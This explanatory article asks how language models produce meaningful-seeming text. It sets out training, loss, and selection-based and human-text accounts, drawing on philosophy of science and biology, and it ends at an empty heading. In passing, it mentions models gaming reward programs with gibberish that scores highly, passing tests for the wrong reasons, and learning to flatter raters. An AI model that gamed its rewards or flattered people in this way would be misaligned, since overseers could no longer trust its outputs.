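# How language models can produce meaningful-seeming text without understanding it

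## What has to be explained

A language model is a computer program that gives each possible next token a probability, based on the text so far, and writes by drawing from those probabilities. A token is a unit of text, which can be a word, part of a word or a character. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train a model on a corpus, a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Nobody writes rules for what its sentences should mean. The trained model can explain a tax form, continue a story or answer a question about Roman roads, and its sentences usually read as though someone had meant them.

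Descartes could imagine a machine that spoke, but not one that arranged its words to suit whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins its survey with his remark because language models appear to have done what he ruled out. Researchers only partly understand how the models do it, and disagree sharply over whether "meaning" is the right word for the result.

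### An author, a copy or an accident

Most strings of words that make sense were either meant by somebody or copied from something that somebody meant. A friend who writes that the train is late wants you to know it. The name "Shakespeare" in the thousandth copy of a biography refers to the poet because a biographer wrote it and a press reproduced it. Nobody has to supervise the copying. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a page that falls out of its binding into a faulty photocopier, and hold that the words on the accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare.

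Occasionally, marks that seem meaningful arise by pure chance. Hilary Putnam's chapter *Brains in a vat* (1981, published online 2012) describes an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would, on reflection, deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him and did not intend to depict him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) replaces the drawing with a sentence. Ants at a picnic happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke has made a claim about Peano, though a false one, since it was Gödel who proved this. The ants have made no claim, and if you read their trail as a sentence, you are supplying that interpretation yourself.

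The output of a language model fits none of these histories neatly. No engineer had the sentence in mind, and whether the model itself can mean anything is disputed. Some output is copied word for word from the corpus, but much of it appears nowhere in the corpus. The output also differs from the ants' accidental sentence, because a language model routinely produces a different and equally suitable string when the question changes. A program that drew twenty tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would not do this, since it would be choosing among roughly 10⁹⁴ strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

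### Five things to explain

"Apparently meaningful" runs together several properties of a text, and an explanation that works for one of them may do nothing for another.

Grammar is the property that has been debated the longest. In 1957 Noam Chomsky claimed that a statistical model would find the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as foreign to English as the same words in reverse order. Current models do better. In a common test, researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The verb should agree with "keys", but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. According to Millière and Buckner, a large body of such experiments shows that models' predictions follow the structure of the sentence, even when the subject and verb are far apart. But a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, as Chomsky's example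 is.

A page of text also has to be coherent, so the heroine must keep her name and the argument must stay on its subject. Older neural networks processed text one word at a time and compressed everything so far into a fixed-size summary. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that such a network loses the early chapters of a novel by the time it reaches the late ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on the tokens before it. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the numbers that encode "bat" can lose their association with the animal.

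A coherent text can still be irrelevant to the question, as a lecture on baseball would be to someone who asked about caves. Relevance is also the property Descartes had in mind, and earlier, rule-based artificial intelligence had lasting trouble with it. Durt observes in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that language models seem to produce relevant text well, because the statistical relations they use often match how people understand a situation.

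Luke's message about Peano is a grammatical, coherent and relevant answer to the question of who proved the theorem, but it is false. Models also produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or made up, usually called hallucinations. We also have to explain why so many of their other statements are true, even though the first and largest stage of training never compares a sentence with the world.

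Novelty matters because without it the other four properties would hardly need an explanation. A photocopier can produce good prose by copying it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge store that people prepared in advance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They think the evidence does rule it out, because models can blend patterns from their corpus into new text. It is harder to say how much of a given sentence is new.

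### Whether the words mean, the model means, or the model understands

People who ask whether a chatbot's answer "means anything" may be asking whether the words mean something, whether the model means something by them, or whether the model understands them. These questions can have different answers. If someone photocopies a page by accident, the words on the copy have meaning, but the photocopier doesn't mean anything by them or understand them.

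The same separation occurs among people, who can utter a sentence with a definite content that they cannot state. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman, Sita, who overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window. She does not know whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. Later she reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." On their analysis, the first speaker's intention determines the content of her report, which Sita plausibly does not know.

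For language models, philosophers disagree on even the most modest of these questions. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may well refer to things in the world, but they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the words have literal meaning, because they think meaning requires intentions that models lack.

Researchers disagree most visibly about whether language models can understand language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed were not saying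 that any existing model understands language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in several fields, and 29% regarded the systems available then as intelligent. Intelligence and understanding are different notions, so that figure does not measure how many thought the systems understood language.

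Some of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the word has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts, and people use it in at least four senses.

In the ability sense, to understand a text is to be able to do the right things with it: answer questions about it, draw inferences, translate it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that engineers have mostly worked with this sense. Understanding in this sense can be tested, but the tests can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer recount how BERT, an early language model, did on a test of arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose which statement went with the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it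 is not. BERT scored close to humans. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. When they rewrote the items to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. This result is consistent with the ability sense, since it showed that BERT lacked the ability the test was meant to measure.

Others define understanding by what is inside the system. In the internal-model sense, a system understands a subject if it contains something that mirrors the subject's relevant structure and uses it to make predictions. This is close to the definition in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides this sense further into having a concept, keeping track of facts, and having a compact principle that connects the facts. A system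 could have the ability without the internal model if it had found another way to reach the right answers.

A stricter, explanatory sense of understanding requires grasping why things happen. *Beyond World Models* (2025) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from falling dominoes to test whether a number is prime. An observer who tracked every domino could predict each fall without grasping that a fact about prime numbers explains the whole pattern. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly tie human understanding to concepts that include causal knowledge.

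Finally, the grounding sense requires a connection to the world outside language. In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds only more Chinese in every entry. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes views in this family as requiring links to perception, action or bodily engagement with the world. In an example from Mitchell and Krakauer, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one. A high test score will not persuade anyone who thinks understanding a tickle means connecting the word with the sensation, while someone who holds the ability view will wonder what the sensation adds. Much of the disagreement over whether models understand is between people who hold these two views.

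### How a model learns to write

The procedure for generating text is not in dispute. Suppose the text so far is "To be or not to". The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with "be" presumably near the top. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The longer text then becomes the input for the next prediction, and this repeats until the answer is complete. A token need not be a meaningful unit. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The loop has no separate step for choosing a message and then finding words for it. Knowing the loop does not tell us whether something like that happens inside the model's calculations.

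The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the program takes a passage from the corpus, computes its probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually came next. The error, called the surprise, is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A token given probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, one given ½ has 1 bit, and one given ¼ has 2 bits. The average surprise over the corpus is the loss. Gradient descent then changes the model's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

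Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use for conversation. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers usually start by collecting prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses just as it earlier learned to predict the corpus. People then rate or rank answers the model has written, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Because people are slow and this training needs very many judgements, a second program often learns to imitate the raters.

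Many recent models also train on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests. The model usually writes out some working before it answers. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded.

The standard of success changes during training. Pretraining favours likeness to the corpus, preference training favours what raters like, and checkable rewards favour correct answers, whether or not a person ever wrote them in that form. This is one reason to be careful about saying that a language model "only predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that predicting tokens is all a model does, since pretraining minimises prediction error. Post-training goes beyond prediction, and in any case a training goal does not describe the mechanism that a model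 develops to meet it. This removes a quick argument that models cannot reason or understand, but it does not show that they can.

### Two capitals

A small example shows what lowering the loss can and cannot do. The corpus consists of two equally frequent sentences, "Paris is the capital of France" and "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and each word is one token.

The first model's only input is the previous word. Half the sentences in the corpus start with "Paris" and half with "Madrid", so the model gives each city probability ½. The next four words are always "is the capital of". "France" follows "of" half the time and "Spain" the other half. At that point the city's name is no longer in the model's input, so the best it can do is give each country probability ½. It therefore produces four sentences, each with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

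| Sentence | Input is the previous word | Input is the whole sentence so far | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | ¼ | ½ | yes |
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | ¼ | ½ | yes |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | ¼ | 0 | no |
| Madrid is the capital of France | ¼ | 0 | no |

For either sentence in the corpus, this model's loss is 1 bit on the first word and 1 bit on the last. The total is 2 bits per sentence, or an average of a third of a bit for each of the six words. More training would not reduce the loss, because the input lacks the information needed to lower it.

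A second model takes the whole sentence so far as its input. Early in training it may also give "France" a probability of ½ after "Paris is the capital of". But the longer input makes a better prediction possible, and gradient descent moves the model towards it. At a probability of 0.9 the surprise at the last word is about 0.15 bits, and as the probability approaches 1 the surprise approaches zero. The fully trained model writes only the two true sentences, at a loss of 1 bit a sentence. The loss cannot go lower because nothing in the input predicts which city will come first.

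Half of the first model's sentences were false and none of the second's are, although training never checked whether a sentence was true. Lowering the loss made the model more accurate because the sentences in the corpus were true. If the corpus had put Paris in Spain and Madrid in France, the loss would still have fallen from 2 bits to 1, but all of the second model's sentences would be false.

All four sentences are grammatical, so the better model did not improve on the weaker one's grammar. The only new sentences in the example were false, and the better model eliminated them by copying its corpus exactly, so it wrote nothing new. Real models write sentences that are both new and true, and a corpus of two sentences is too small to show how.

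It does show why it is hard to tell what is responsible. Without the pressure to lower the loss, the second model would not have learned to connect the country with the city, and without a true corpus, the same pressure would have filled its output with errors. On the selection account, output looks meaningful because of this pressure, which keeps or strengthens whatever scores well. On the human-text account, it looks meaningful because it reproduces structure that people put into their writing. On the reader account, readers give the output its meaning, as they might give meaning to the ants' trail. On the representation account, output looks meaningful because the model has internal states that stand for what the text is about.

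## The selection account: training keeps what works

In the two-capitals example, the better model came to pair each city with its country, without any explanation of what a capital is, because adjustments in that direction lowered the loss. On the selection account, the same kind of process, at a vastly larger scale, makes a chatbot's answers look as though someone meant them. A process that makes small changes and keeps or strengthens whatever scores well can produce a very capable system, even if neither the process nor the system understands why the result works.

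The best-known example comes from biology. A spider spins a regular web that catches flies, presumably without understanding why it works, though an engineer could explain it. Spiders with slightly better webs left more offspring, and the skill built up over millions of years. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". Darwin showed how something could become well suited to a purpose without anyone understanding that purpose, which many people before him had thought obviously impossible.

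A chatbot's answer to a question about a tax form invites the older assumption that competence requires comprehension, because such an answer would normally come from someone who understood the question. If competence can develop without comprehension, the answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. That doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, though. Natural selection produced people, who understand many things, without understanding anything itself. The account requires only that a model *could* write a suitable answer without understanding it.

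### One step of training

Suppose a model receives the input "Madrid is the capital of" and gives France and Spain a probability of 0.5 each. The program computes these probabilities from two scores, one per word. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of both results. Two equal scores, such as 0 and 0, therefore give probabilities of 0.5 each.

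In the corpus, the next word is "Spain". The program works out how quickly the loss would change if each score rose a little. For this kind of loss the rule is short: take the word's probability, and subtract 1 if it is the word that actually came next. That gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for Spain and 0.5 for France. A positive number means that a higher score would raise the loss, so the program moves each score the opposite way, by that number times a step size. With a step size of 1, Spain's score rises to 0.5 and France's falls to −0.5. The scores now differ by 1, which makes Spain's probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, and the loss at this word falls from 1 bit to about 0.45. (The subtraction rule assumes natural logarithms. In bits, the slopes would be about 1.44 times as large.)

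A second step raises the probability of "Spain" to about 0.82, with a loss of 0.28 bits, and a third raises it to about 0.87, with a loss of 0.20 bits. The steps shrink because less error is left to correct.

Spain the country played no part in the calculation, whose only inputs were two probabilities and the word that happened to come next.

In a real model, the scores come from a long calculation with billions of internal numbers, or weights, so the program can change the scores only by changing the weights. It works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight affects the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly. The same weights produce the predictions for every other sentence, so a step that improves the prediction about Madrid also slightly shifts the predictions about Paris and tax forms. Later steps tend to reverse a change that helps with one sentence but hurts a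 thousand others, while changes that help across many sentences tend to accumulate. This is how the selection account explains why training might produce a general skill, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, even though each step responds only to particular words.

### How close the comparison with evolution is

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training resembles evolution so closely that people should stop calling it learning. In their account, the random starting weights supply the first variation, and each gradient step is a small mutation. The corpus is the environment, and the demand for accurate prediction is the selection pressure. Human ratings later act as a second filter, which they liken to sexual selection.

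Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's main example is a rule of Dutch that no parent teaches. Speakers can shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*. In *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"), *dat* and *is* are also adjacent, but nobody contracts them, because they are not neighbours in the structure of the sentence. A network that did not follow this restriction would predict Dutch text slightly worse, so training moves away from such networks, and the rule emerges without anyone stating it. In an informal session, Google's Gemini told the two cases apart and gave a structural reason, but one session is weak evidence of how the model acquired the rule. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say the real test is constructions so rare that even a corpus of trillions of words would hardly contain them, but about which native speakers still have firm intuitions.

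They compare training to evolution to support an argument about how children acquire grammar. Noam Chomsky held that the speech children hear is too limited to settle the rules, so they must be born with a capacity that restricts which grammars they can acquire. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi has argued that language models refute this, because they acquire grammar without such a capacity. The refutation fails if training corresponds to the evolution of a species rather than to one child's early years, because a trained model would then be comparable to a newborn. The transformer's design, which they call a "digital genome", also limits what training can find.

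But pretraining doesn't fit their own definition of evolution, which is blind variation and environmental selection over populations across generations. In the step that took Spain from 0.5 to 0.73, there was only one model, with no population of rivals to select from. The change wasn't blind either, because the program used the error to calculate which way to move the scores, whereas a mutation arises whether or not it would help the organism. Chance does enter, since the starting weights are random and each step uses only a small sample of the corpus, which makes its direction somewhat erratic, but the steps still tend to reduce the loss. A developer could find the same direction by trial and error, nudging each weight in turn and measuring the change in the loss, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion trials per step.

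Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that "survival" and "death" are metaphors here. The selection account mostly does not depend on them. Like evolution, training is cumulative and shapes a system according to a criterion, without a plan of the finished product.

The paper's use of Dennett's work has a similar problem. Dennett distinguished four kinds of creature by how they come to behave well. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour that natural selection has shaped, while Skinnerian creatures also repeat whatever has brought them rewards. Popperian creatures can imagine an action before trying it, and Gregorian creatures also use tools that others have made, above all language. The paper places language models among the Darwinian creatures, on the grounds that a model is not an agent that receives rewards for its actions. This fairly describes pretraining, but the parts of post-training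 that reward high-scoring answers come close to what the paper describes as Skinnerian learning.

The paper also concludes that models lack genuine intentionality, the capacity to have states that are about things in the world, because their environment requires only prediction. That conclusion rests on inferring a model's inner workings from the goal of its training, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning, organisms shaped by natural selection to reproduce could think only about reproduction.

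### Predicting behaviour from the training task

If you know that a bird species buries seeds and comes back for them months later, you can guess that it probably has a good memory for places. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on stored food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying language models in the same way. Researchers would first use the task, the kind of text and the design of the network to work out the problem a model was trained to solve, then predict where the model will do well and badly.

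Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of internet text. A model trained this way should favour probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as deciphering a code. McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would be higher when the task was common, when the correct answer was probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input was probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Some of GPT-4's scores are shown below.

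| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate English into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a simple cipher | the sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a long-standing internet convention and is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

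GPT-4's wrong answer is a grammatical and rather lively English sentence almost unrelated to the cipher text, whereas a faulty decoding program would probably have printed scrambled letters. The model showed the same pattern in arithmetic. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

This is good evidence that the training criterion affects performance on tasks very different from prediction, since McCoy and colleagues derived the pattern of errors from the criterion before they looked for it. It does not show that the criterion matters more than the text. The probabilities that caused GPT-4's errors are those of human writing, so the human-text account predicts the same errors.

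The scores are now out of date, and the analysis covered only next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues left post-training for later work because they conjectured that the much longer first stage does more to shape a model. Developers have since trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a correct decoding however improbable it looks, so the conjecture may hold less well for newer models. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge a known weakness of the method in biology, citing Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 critique. Not every trait of an organism is there because it was useful. Likewise, a model may have habits that its training never favoured and that arose as by-products of something else.

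### Where something gets selected

"Training keeps what works" covers several processes with different standards of what works. Two of them take place outside training altogether.

| What is kept or changed | Criterion | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, in pretraining | low surprise at the next token | adjustment of a single model |
| Answers that people rate | what raters prefer, often as a second program estimates it | comparison of variant answers, then adjustment of a single model |
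| Answers that a program can check | passing the check | comparison of variant answers, then adjustment of a single model |
| Candidate versions of a model | the developer's tests, costs and view of what users want | selection among variants |
| Outputs that people share | being funny, impressive or alarming enough to pass on | selection among variants |

The comparison with natural selection fits the middle rows better than the first. When a model attempts a problem several times, its attempts differ partly by chance, and some fail. But a program then uses the scores to adjust the weights of the one model that wrote all the attempts, whereas in natural selection the successful variants would reproduce and the failed ones would die out.

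When a developer trains several versions of a model and releases one, that is selection in the ordinary sense. People also select when they post outputs on social media. They share the ones that surprise or alarm them, such as an impressive sonnet or a recipe that would be poisonous, and rarely share adequate emails. This changes what the public thinks a typical output is like, but it does not change the model. The posts can affect a later model if they end up in its training data.

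### Does survival explain success?

An old argument in the philosophy of science suggests that explanations of this type are inadequate. Scientific realists hold that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen offered a Darwinian alternative. We might say that a mouse runs from a cat because it correctly perceives the cat as an enemy. A Darwinian can say instead that species that failed to cope with their enemies no longer exist. Scientists likewise drop theories that predict badly, so it should not surprise us that the ones we still have predict well.

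*Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (2024) defends a version of the realist argument for machines. Van Fraassen's alternative also has an obvious version for machines, in which developers abandoned the models that wrote nonsense, so the models people use write text that makes sense.

Peter Lipton objected to van Fraassen's account with the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does, which depends largely on that person's genes. Critics said that, in the same way, the rejection of failed theories may explain why the theories we hold are successful, but not why any one of them succeeds. Kukla (1996, published online 2022) sided with the critics in *Antirealist Explanations of the Success of Science*, agreeing with Jarrett Leplin that the Darwinian explanation is not the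 kind the debate calls for. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen by arguing that once selectionists have explained why we chose successful theories, they need not also explain why each one succeeds.

Whatever its merits for science, that defence does not work for chatbots if selection only rejects failures. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of twenty tokens. Even if a trillion trillion of them were suitable answers to some question, a program that drew strings at random would need about 10⁷⁰ draws to find one. Rejecting bad candidates can help only if something has already made good ones reasonably common, and that earlier improvement still needs explaining.

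Philosophers of biology have debated the same gap more precisely. Elliott Sober holds that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population but never why a particular organism has it. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, lays out Sober's argument using organisms that reproduce without a mate and pass on their traits. Selection favours trait G over trait B, so a parent with G has two offspring, both with G, while an organism with B has none. If selection had favoured B instead, those two offspring would not have had B. Either they would never have existed, or they would have had G, like their parent. Sober concludes that selection affected which organisms existed, not what any of them was like. He compares selection to his sweet tooth, which explains why he has a dessert in front of him but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

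Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. A complicated trait such as an eye depends on many genetic changes. When selection increases the number of organisms with the first few changes, it makes the next change more likely to occur in one of them. Without that earlier selection, very likely no organism would have the complete eye. Sober's supporters can accept this and still insist that any particular organism got its eye from its parents.

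Birch thinks Sober's test is faulty. It counts selection as part of the explanation only if reversing the selection would have given that same organism the other trait. Birch imagines a dark moth whose parents both carried the gene for dark colouring, in a place where pale moths never live long enough to breed. If the parents had carried the pale gene, this moth would not have been pale, because it would never have existed. By Sober's test, the parents' genes do not help explain the moth's colour, which is absurd. Birch prefers Michael Strevens's procedure, which is to construct the most plausible story in which the organism has the other trait and see what would have had to be different. By that standard, selection can be part of the explanation.

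Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, suspects that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Neander's side wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has its trait, while Sober's wants to explain only one contrast within that fact. Cheng still thinks Sober's general claim is false. One counterexample is horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes from something other than a parent.

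Pretraining passes even the test that Birch considers too strict. The same network first gives Spain a probability of 0.5 and later 0.73. If the corpus had put Madrid in France, it would have ended up favouring France. So the training criterion explains why this particular model has the disposition, not just why the models we have kept tend to have it.

A defender of Sober might reply that each update creates a new model, much as van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro treat each update as a tiny generation. The new model would then have had its disposition from the moment it came into existence, like the offspring with trait G. The selection account escapes this objection because gradient descent differs from natural selection in how new variants arise. Selection in Sober's example had no influence on which traits the parent passed on, whereas the error in training determines how the next set of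 weights differs from the last. The training criterion therefore affects what each new model is like as well as whether it is kept.

The objection still applies to the last two rows of the table. If a friend shows you a brilliant chatbot poem picked out of a hundred, the picking explains why you are seeing a good poem, but not how the model managed to write one.

Lipton's example also raises a question that gradient descent doesn't answer. We may know that training gave a model its grasp of capital cities, in the ability sense, without knowing what in the network produces the right answers. Philosophers of science disagree over whether this kind of internal explanation competes with a selectionist one. *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* reports that K. Brad Wray considers truth and selection rival explanations, while Lee considers them complementary, and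 it argues that Lee's position takes the realist explanation for granted. The case for compatibility seems stronger for language models, because how the weights changed and what they now do are different questions, and researchers can investigate the second by examining the network.

### Why the criterion should favour sense

If training keeps what scores well, meaningful output depends on sense and truth scoring well, and we can ask whether they do at each stage of training. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) approaches this through Nicholas Shea's account of success for an animal, in which what a behaviour is for depends on what made it persist. For example, a frog snaps its tongue at little black flying things. The habit persisted because those things were mostly flies, which are food, so a snap that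 catches something inedible is a failure even if it looked just like a fly.

Pretraining reinforces probable continuations. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland, but it correctly predicts what people write, and pretraining measures only that prediction. Sensible continuations are often probable, at least in a large and good enough corpus. But when the most likely continuation is false or incoherent, pretraining would not penalize the error.

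Training on human ratings is different because what an answer means affects how the weights change. People mark an answer down because it is false or unhelpful, and the weights are adjusted accordingly. Williams infers that producing true answers can be one of the tasks of a model trained this way. A safer conclusion is that the task can be to produce answers that raters judge to be true, since raters cannot penalise errors they don't notice, and some prefer flattery to correction.

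A dispute about why science succeeds offers a parallel. In Wray's version of the selectionist explanation, scientists' interests and preferences determine which theories survive. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* objects that science would then resemble art, where success appears to follow fashion, and seeks a firmer basis in the external physical world. Ratings depend on preferences in much the way Wray describes. Checkable answers, such as sums, give training a standard that does not shift with taste. But only some of what people ask can be checked this way, and a program can pass its tests for the wrong reasons.

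These later stages also depend on the first. Raters cannot reward a sensible answer that the model never writes, and an untrained network would almost never write one. So pretraining has to make sensible text common first, although its criterion does not measure whether text makes sense.

Suppose a developer shuffled all the words in the corpus into random order and trained the same network on the result. Gradient descent would work the same way, reducing the loss until the model's probabilities matched how common each word was. The model would then produce gibberish in which "the" appeared about as often as it does in ordinary English. The selection account describes this training run as accurately as it describes a chatbot's, so we have to look at the corpus to explain why only the chatbot produces coherent sentences.

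## The human-text account: the sense was already in the writing

According to the human-text account, a language model's output seems meaningful because the model learned patterns from text by people who had something to say. Those people ordered their words to express what they meant, and shuffling a corpus removes that order while keeping every word. If the patterns left by their choices are enough to produce meaningful-seeming text, the model doesn't need a message of its own.

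The writers lived in the same world, so their sentences agree with each other far more often than they would by chance. For example, thousands of people who never met have written about Madrid, and most of them meant the same city and were right about which country it is in. A program that predicts text can use this agreement without checking any sentence against a map.

### The company a word keeps

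Suppose you come across the invented word "brindock" in the sentence "The vet said our brindock had worms." A brindock is probably a pet. Then you read "She threw the ball and the brindock brought it back", and it is probably a dog. You could infer this from the surrounding words, which you already knew, without anyone defining the word or pointing at a brindock.

Linguists call the general idea the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. It goes back to the 1950s, to Zellig Harris and to J. R. Firth, who wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, separates a strong reading of the hypothesis from a moderate one. On the strong reading, a word's meaning is its pattern of use among other words. On the moderate reading, the pattern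 is only part of the meaning, and Resnik notes that Harris himself claimed only that the pattern correlates with some aspect of meaning. The moderate reading is enough for the human-text account, which requires only that word patterns carry enough traces of meaning for a model to write sensibly, whatever meaning turns out to be.

Some of the traces are indirect. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which writers rarely mention together. Both appear near the word "outnumbered", because the novel centres on about 3,000 Parisian insurgents who fought some 60,000 troops, and at Thermopylae 300 Spartans helped hold off a vast Persian army. A model that has to compress its corpus into a limited set of numbers can connect the two through this shared word, then build further connections on that link. It may therefore pick up a relation that no single writer stated.

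Models can also pick up prejudice from human writing. The meaning of "nurse" includes working in healthcare. Nurses are also likely to wear blue at work, at least in America at present, but that isn't part of the word's meaning. And a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, because most nurses are women, but that wouldn't justify assuming that a woman at a party is a nurse. All of these facts produce the same kind of pattern in text, and Resnik argues that pretraining gives a model no way to tell them apart. He concludes that developers cannot get rid of harmful bias in models of the present design. Whether or not he is right about that, the human-text account predicts that if the sense in a model's output comes from human writing, the prejudice in that writing should appear there too.

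Resnik also points to a precaution that developers take in post-training. When they train a model to score well with a program that imitates human raters, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from the pretrained model. Without the penalty, the model can start to write gibberish that the program scores highly. The penalty keeps the output readable by holding the model close to human writing. This counts against any version of the selection account that attributes sensible output mainly to the ratings.

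### What Shannon did with a book

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published some imitations of English that he had made by hand. For a crude one, he picked each word independently, with common words more likely to come up, and got a string that starts "representing and speedily is an good apt or come". For a better one, he let each word depend on the word before it. He opened a book at random and picked a word, turned to another page and read until that word came up again, wrote down the word that followed it, and repeated the search with that new word. The result includes the phrase "frontal attack on an English writer", but the phrases never combine into a statement.

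Each pair of neighbouring words in Shannon's better imitation comes from something an author wrote on purpose, so the phrases sound like English. The text stops making sense after a few words because he borrowed nothing longer than a pair.

Shannon then asked how predictable English is when more of the preceding text is available. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measures this by entropy, the average number of binary digits per letter in the most efficient encoding of the language. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per letter. Shannon had earlier estimated about 2.3 bits, roughly half the maximum, by considering only effects that extend over eight letters or fewer, such as the strong tendency of H to follow T. For the 1951 paper, he had people guess a text letter by letter, and from their successes he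 estimated an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the guesser knows a long stretch of the preceding text. That is about as uncertain as a choice among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters.

The guessers knew how to spell, but they could also follow what the passage was about, and a writer's next word depends on both. Some of the patterns in English text exist because the text is about something, and a model that lowers its loss on long passages can learn from those patterns as well as from spelling. Predictability is not the same as meaning, though, since a page that only repeats "ha" is perfectly predictable but has little meaning.

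The longer a passage is, the more of its order comes from reasoning or storytelling. Kevin Kelly makes this point in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a popular essay on his blog, The Technium. He says a grammar book is nearly enough for composing one sentence, but a coherent paragraph takes logic, and the articles, debates and stories in a corpus hold that logic in the arrangement of their words. He also claims that a written essay contains, in some small way, its author's actual thinking. The human-text account doesn't depend on that claim, because a reader can follow the reasoning in a printed proof, and a program could copy the proof's form, even though no reasoning takes place in the book itself.

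### Libraries, markets and chatbots

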